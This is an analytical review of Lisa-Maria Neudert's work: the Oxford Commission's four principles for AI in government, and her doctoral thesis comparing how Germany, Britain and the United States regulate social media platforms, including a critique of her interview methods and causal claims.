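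The commission's first paper was *Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance* (Neudert and Howard, 2020). The principles are inclusive design, informed procurement, purposeful implementation and persistent accountability.

Inclusive design means building systems that work for everyone they affect and letting the public see how they work. The authors give the example of software that sets lower credit limits for women because past lending favoured men. A welfare agency that trained software on its own past decisions could repeat old injustices in the same way. The authors want agencies to check their data for such bias and developers to hire more diverse teams. Neudert had earlier said in a short profile for the University of Oxford that inclusive development and diverse data would strongly affect how people adopted AI.

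Informed procurement means that an agency understands a product before buying it, including where the data came from, what the model produces and how the supplier governs itself. Two later studies, summarised in the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance's *AI in the Public Service* (2021), show why this is difficult. Thomas Vogl found that British councils had some success with chatbots and back-office automation but needed to define their problems more clearly before looking for AI to solve them. Godofredo Ramizo Jr. interviewed senior officials about smart-city projects in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, and found that governments bargained from a weaker position when technology companies had more resources and influence. Better training for buyers would help councils define their problems, but would probably do much less to improve governments' bargaining position.

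Purposeful implementation means deciding which tasks suit AI, then training staff and changing procedures to fit. One example from Neudert and Howard is software that sorts emergency calls by urgency. Someone has to decide whether a call handler may overrule the software, and what happens when the handler disagrees with its ranking. Neudert and Howard offered no guidance on such conflicts, though they observed that officials had little.

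Persistent accountability means checking a system for as long as an agency uses it. In the emergency-call case, the call handler should understand the software's basic functions, and government specialists should understand it in more depth. Suppliers should disclose major updates, faults and security breaches, and outside auditors should be able to inspect the system.

The authors also wanted AI systems to show at all times how and why a model performed as it did. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out today's large language models. In her thesis, Neudert describes platform companies' technologies as so complex that even their operators cannot explain how they work.

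### From principles to practice

An official could use the four principles as a checklist of subjects to raise with a supplier, but not to decide whether to sign the contract, because they include no thresholds, required tests or model clauses. Each principle ends with questions, including when a human must supervise an automated decision, which is probably what an official would most want to know. Neudert and Howard called the paper a "thinkpiece" and a starting point. Ramizo's study went further by matching its advice to different types of project, as BigDATAwire (2021) reported.

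The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance also changed its wording. In the summary of its final report, it still wanted an informed agency to guide procurement, but a few pages later it said that procurement must be "transparent" and that implementation must be "informed". These demands differ because an agency can understand a product thoroughly and still keep the contract secret.

The commissioners proposed an international scientific body on AI in public services, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and a tribunal to settle disputes between governments, companies and civil society groups. Governments that joined the tribunal would have to waive claims of sovereign immunity, and companies would give up the right to appeal elsewhere. The commissioners also recommended training and toolkits for officials, public disclosure of where governments use AI, and a certification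 system. They suggested a feasibility study for the two international bodies as the next step.

No government appears to have adopted the four principles as policy, and the tribunal does not appear to have been set up. The principles most clearly influenced the commission's own recommendations. Howard later co-founded an international scientific panel, the IPIE, but it studies the information environment, not AI in public services.

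## How states regulate platforms: policy advice and the doctoral thesis

Neudert began her work on platform regulation by giving policy advice. In her doctoral thesis, she then asked why three democracies with similar problems had responded so differently, and how power shifted between governments and companies in the process.

### Advice to governments

On 10 April 2019 Neudert testified before the Bundestag's committee on digital policy. She named three dangers facing Germany: disinformation, automated accounts, and ineffective laws and self-regulation. She drew on *Government Responses to Malicious Use of Social Media* (2018), a report she had written with Bradshaw and Howard for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. The report examined countermeasures in 42 countries.

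Three of its findings worried her. Authoritarian governments were using democracies' new laws as a pretext for censorship. Social networks were deciding which posts were legal, with little transparency. Many measures treated symptoms but did not address the companies' business of competing for users' attention.

She proposed modest remedies, asking platforms to report basic figures about activity on their services, open their data to outsiders and keep archives of advertisements. These steps would help researchers measure the problem but would not change the business model she had criticised. She also expected false stories to move to encrypted chat services such as WhatsApp, where public data would reveal much less.

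Her other policy writing from these years is mostly about campaigns. In 2019 she wrote a study of polarisation and campaign technology for the European Parliament with Marchal, and *Ready to Vote*, on British campaigning, with Howard. In her thesis, Neudert cites her own 2020 work, probably her article in *The Political Quarterly*, for the argument that platforms escaped oversight in the Cambridge Analytica scandal because no British regulator had a clear mandate. The scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, broke in 2018. *The Road Ahead* (2021), written with Bradshaw, covers civil society's responses to disinformation.

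### The four resources

The thesis uses a broad definition of regulation from the legal scholar Julia Black: a sustained and focused attempt to change how others behave. Negotiations and threats can therefore count as regulation, as well as laws. Neudert argues that regulating platforms takes four resources:

- Information: specialist and technical knowledge, including timely and reliable data about what the companies do.
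- Authority: the legal or practical power to demand, forbid, guarantee and adjudicate.
- Treasure: money, which can also buy the other resources.
- Organised expertise: professional staff with relevant knowledge and experience.

She adapted this list from older ones. In 1983 the political scientist Christopher Hood proposed that governments use nodality (a central place in information networks), authority, treasure and organisation. Neudert keeps authority and treasure, replaces nodality with information, and takes organised expertise from a later extension of Hood's scheme by Patrick Dunleavy and Leandro Carrera. Hood thought governments had such resources simply because they were governments. Neudert disagrees because states can lack them and companies can have them.

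Here she follows Black, who argued that private actors can also have the capacity to regulate, and that a regulator can "enrol" others who have the resources it lacks. Black listed six such resources: information, expertise, money, authority and legitimacy, strategic position, and organisational capacity. Neudert found that these overlapped and settled on four. Her four also overlap, and in the German case she mostly discusses money and expertise together.

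A state that can obtain these resources has regulatory capacity. It exercises power when it uses them to try to change a company's behaviour. If two regulators can both fine a platform but only one starts proceedings, only that one exercises power. Officials' judgement of their own position also matters. Some may decide they know too little about content moderation to regulate it, while others with the same knowledge may pass a law demanding more data.

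The definition of power is the weakest part of the framework. Neudert borrows it from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. But she also counts attempts that a company resists as power, which makes it easy to find state power in a new law regardless of what the law achieves. Her German and American chapters also define power as a capacity, although her framework chapter distinguishes power from capacity.

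### Interviews and documents

Neudert reports 93 interviews, but her figures for the three countries add up to 92 interviews with 93 people, apparently because two people took part in one British interview.

| | United Kingdom | Germany | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview period | Mar–Dec 2021 | Jan–Apr 2023 | Mar 2024–Jun 2025 | |
| Interviews | 33 | 26 | 33 | 92 |
| Participants | 34 | 26 | 33 | 93 |
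| Government and regulators | 19 | 9 | 1 | 29 |
| Platforms and technology | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Academia, civil society and law | 10 | 16 | 27 | 53 |
| Policy documents | 30 | 30 | 43 | 103 |

She combined the interviews and documents through process tracing, which means reconstructing the order of events and looking for how one led to another. She was especially interested in how the people involved understood those events.

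The samples differ greatly. The only German participant in the platform category had hosted a podcast for Facebook and was working as a freelance consultant, so Neudert added public statements by companies and their trade associations. In the United States, she interviewed one serving and nine former officials, but nobody then working in Congress or the courts.

She published a version of the British chapter in *Internet Policy Review* in 2023 and a version of the German chapter in the *Journal of Information Policy* in 2024. The American chapter was under review when she completed the thesis.

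### Germany: a law passed in anger?

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, became law in 2017. It applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, they had 24 hours to remove or block obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. Companies that failed to comply risked fines of up to €50 million. The law relied on existing speech offences, such as incitement to hatred and defamation, and created no new ones.

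The justice minister, Heiko Maas, had first tried cooperation. In 2015, as hateful posts about refugees spread, he set up a task force with Facebook, Google and Twitter. The companies promised to review complaints and remove illegal posts within 24 hours, but evaluations in 2016 raised doubts about whether they were doing so. Maas presented a draft law in March 2017, and the Bundestag passed it just before the summer recess. The Left voted against it and the Greens abstained. (Neudert also lists the AfD among the opponents, but the party won its first Bundestag seats only that September.)

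She explains this speed using the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that a proposal succeeds when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together, often because someone pushes to connect them. Maas connected them with the principle that what is forbidden offline is also forbidden online. Neudert adds that the state was short of resources. Officials knew little about how platforms moderated content, older laws gave them few means of enforcement, and they could not hire enough people to check posts themselves.

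In her methods chapter, Neudert uses a 2016 visit to Facebook's offices as an example of a causal pathway. Gerd Billen, the state secretary in Maas's ministry, felt that the company's representatives treated him disrespectfully, and he told Maas. The same day, Maas gave up on voluntary measures and put his staff to work on a law.

The story comes from a single interviewee, Alexander Sängerlaub, an expert on the law, who told it in February 2023. Neudert cites no document about the visit and no account by Billen or Maas. In one of her two versions, the staff began work on a law, and in the other they resumed it, so the visit may only have revived an existing plan.

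Jens Zimmermann, the member of parliament who had invited her to testify in 2019, remembered a different turning point. When he asked a Facebook representative in committee how many moderators the company had in Germany, the representative replied that this was a trade secret. Both men may be right, since one story is about the ministry and the other about parliament. The stories are better evidence that officials felt the companies did not take them seriously than that either meeting led to the law.

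Neudert writes that NetzDG "wrested control from the platforms", but the results look more modest. A 2021 study by Marc Liesching and colleagues, which she cites, found that platforms removed only a marginal amount of content under the law. The division of costs does fit her argument that the state was drawing on the companies' resources. The law cost €20.4 million in its first three years, of which the ministry paid €2.2 million and the platforms paid the rest.

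In 2019, she told the Bundestag committee that decisions about legality had moved to private companies. In the thesis she still reports this objection, but she presents the arrangement mainly as a way for the state to regain power.

The EU's Digital Services Act largely replaced NetzDG in 2024. Like NetzDG, it requires complaint procedures and transparency reports. It sets no fixed deadlines for removing content, but it adds audits and risk assessments for the largest services. Neudert warns against concluding that Germany exported its law. Other governments dealt with the same companies and may have reached similar rules for similar reasons.

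### Britain: delay and "capacity capture"

Britain took much longer to legislate. The government began consulting on online safety in 2017 and published proposals in 2019 and a revised draft bill in 2021. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. Neudert held her British interviews in 2021, and one participant described the plans as "stuck".

She attributes much of the delay to what she calls regulatory capacity capture, in which companies weaken the state by withholding resources it needs or sharing only what suits them. This differs from ordinary regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Officials told her they struggled to meet the government's own standards of evidence because the platforms had the data. Platforms regularly turned down requests, including for data on the effects of their policies on anti-vaccine content.

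The government set aside about £110 million for passing and implementing the law, while Meta spent $13 billion on safety between 2016 and 2021. The comparison is rough because Meta's figure is not specific to Britain. Four of the five industry participants had previously worked in British government departments, but none of the officials had come from industry.

During the pandemic, officials asked platforms to act against harmful but legal posts, though the government had no power to order this. In 2020, after false claims linking 5G to Covid-19 led to arson attacks on phone masts, the culture secretary Oliver Dowden summoned the companies and demanded stricter policies, and they agreed. The government relied on the companies' control over their own services, and no law set limits on such requests.

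The Online Safety Act writes some of this reliance into law. Platforms must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice and can require companies to provide information and let it observe their algorithms as they run. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Neudert calls this approach "regulated self-regulation" and considers it perhaps the Act's most significant achievement. But she warns that Ofcom will depend too heavily on the companies unless it has its own technical staff and information. In September 2025, Ofcom had still not published the list of services that would face the strictest duties.

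Her interviews show that officials feared capture, but they are weaker evidence that it happened. She doesn't identify a clause that the companies managed to remove or soften. The lack of data alone can't explain the timing either, because the platforms still held most of the data when Parliament passed the Act. But since 2021 the government had changed the bill, dropping its plans for legal but harmful content seen by adults, which critics considered a threat to free speech.

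### The United States: busy but fragmented

Neudert rejects the common view that platforms in the United States are unregulated, although the country has no comprehensive federal law on platform safety. Since 2016, the Federal Trade Commission has fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy violations, and Congress has removed platforms' legal immunity for content that supports sex trafficking. A 2024 law lets the president ban foreign-controlled apps such as TikTok or force their sale. Other measures were short-lived. Joe Biden revoked Donald Trump's 2020 order on online censorship, and Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

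Her choice of measures affects these findings. She includes congressional hearings, failed bills, tariffs and support for chip manufacturing, which make the field look more active. She leaves out antitrust cases because they are not about safety, although they are one of the strongest ways the American government confronts these companies.

She concludes from the interviews that government and platforms have become "entangled", depending on each other for staff and money. Johannes Bauer, chief economist at the Federal Communications Commission, said that people who leave government for platforms typically earn two or three times as much. Several participants also thought that the US government was reluctant to regulate companies it saw as essential to competing with China.

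The companies also know far more about their services than the government does. A senior executive at a very large social media company told Neudert that the main goal of dealing with government was to prevent harmful interference in the business, and that limiting information was an easy way to avoid unwanted scrutiny. This is some of her best evidence that companies withhold data deliberately, because it comes from a company insider.

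Finally, the government relied on platforms to remove posts that the First Amendment barred it from removing itself. Federal agencies flagged such posts during the pandemic and around elections, which critics saw as pressure on companies to censor lawful speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court set no limits on the practice because it found that the challengers lacked standing to sue. Neudert thinks clear legal mandates, like those in Britain and the EU, make such overreach less likely.

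### Do resources explain the outcomes?

In her thesis, Neudert finds that Germany, Britain and the United States had similar resources: legal authority they could not readily use, enough money to regulate but far less than the platforms, and little independent information or expertise. Yet Germany passed a strict law, Britain a flexible one and the United States no comprehensive law. Similar resources can't explain such different results, which makes it hard to accept the claim in her abstract that the capacity to mobilise resources determines regulatory outcomes.

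She answers that officials interpreted their position differently. German officials saw defiance that called for a firm response, and British officials saw resources that a law could use. In the United States, many participants accepted the entanglement as normal or even useful. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open why their interpretations differed so much.

Robert Gorwa gives a more political explanation in another Oxford thesis, *Platform governance*. He asks why some governments confront platforms while others work with them, and points to domestic demand for change, the government's ability to supply it, and beliefs about how far the state should intervene. His cases are NetzDG, an Australian law on violent material, and the Christchurch Call, a voluntary agreement that New Zealand promoted.

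These factors fit the differences between the countries Neudert studied well. Germany had an election approaching, an ambitious minister and a legal tradition that accepts limits on speech. In the United States, the First Amendment and a divided Congress hindered regulation. Neudert reports all of this but gives it less weight. However, Gorwa did not study Britain or the United States, and factors this broad could probably fit many outcomes. The two accounts also overlap, because Gorwa counts regulatory capacity as part of a government's ability to supply change.

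Neudert's framework explains the three countries' similarities better than their differences. All three governments relied on the platforms' staff, software and data instead of trying to moderate social media themselves. Germany probably acted in 2017 for political reasons, but its law left moderation to the platforms partly because the government lacked staff and data.

### What an insider's interviews can show

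Neudert knew several of her interviewees and took precautions to keep this from shaping her results. About 15 to 30 minutes before each interview, she started a set of notes on her relationship with the person and what she expected to hear. Before meeting one technology lobbyist, she realised she expected rehearsed answers, so she prepared more hypothetical questions. After an acquaintance cut a story short, assuming she already knew it, she began reminding people that she was there as a researcher. She also noticed that she kept returning to the transcripts of senior or eloquent people, although these were not always the most useful.

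These habits can make an interviewer fairer, but they can't make up for having few interviewees from the companies. Only 11 participants came from platforms and technology, so most of what she reports about the companies' motives comes from outsiders, many of whom were frustrated with the companies. One participant in the German case wondered whether platforms' staff in Germany had enough access to information, or whether their American managers withheld it from them.

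She acknowledges that hindsight and selective memory may have affected the German interviews, which took place more than five years after the law passed. She also notes that process tracing does not establish causes in a statistical sense, that three rich Western democracies offer little basis for generalising about other countries, and that measuring the size of each side's resources would take quantitative research.

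The interviews are good evidence of how officials saw their own position, especially in Britain, where Neudert recorded their views before the law passed. They are much weaker evidence of what caused a law. Dated drafts and internal emails from the German justice ministry, for example, could show whether work on NetzDG had already begun when Billen visited Facebook.
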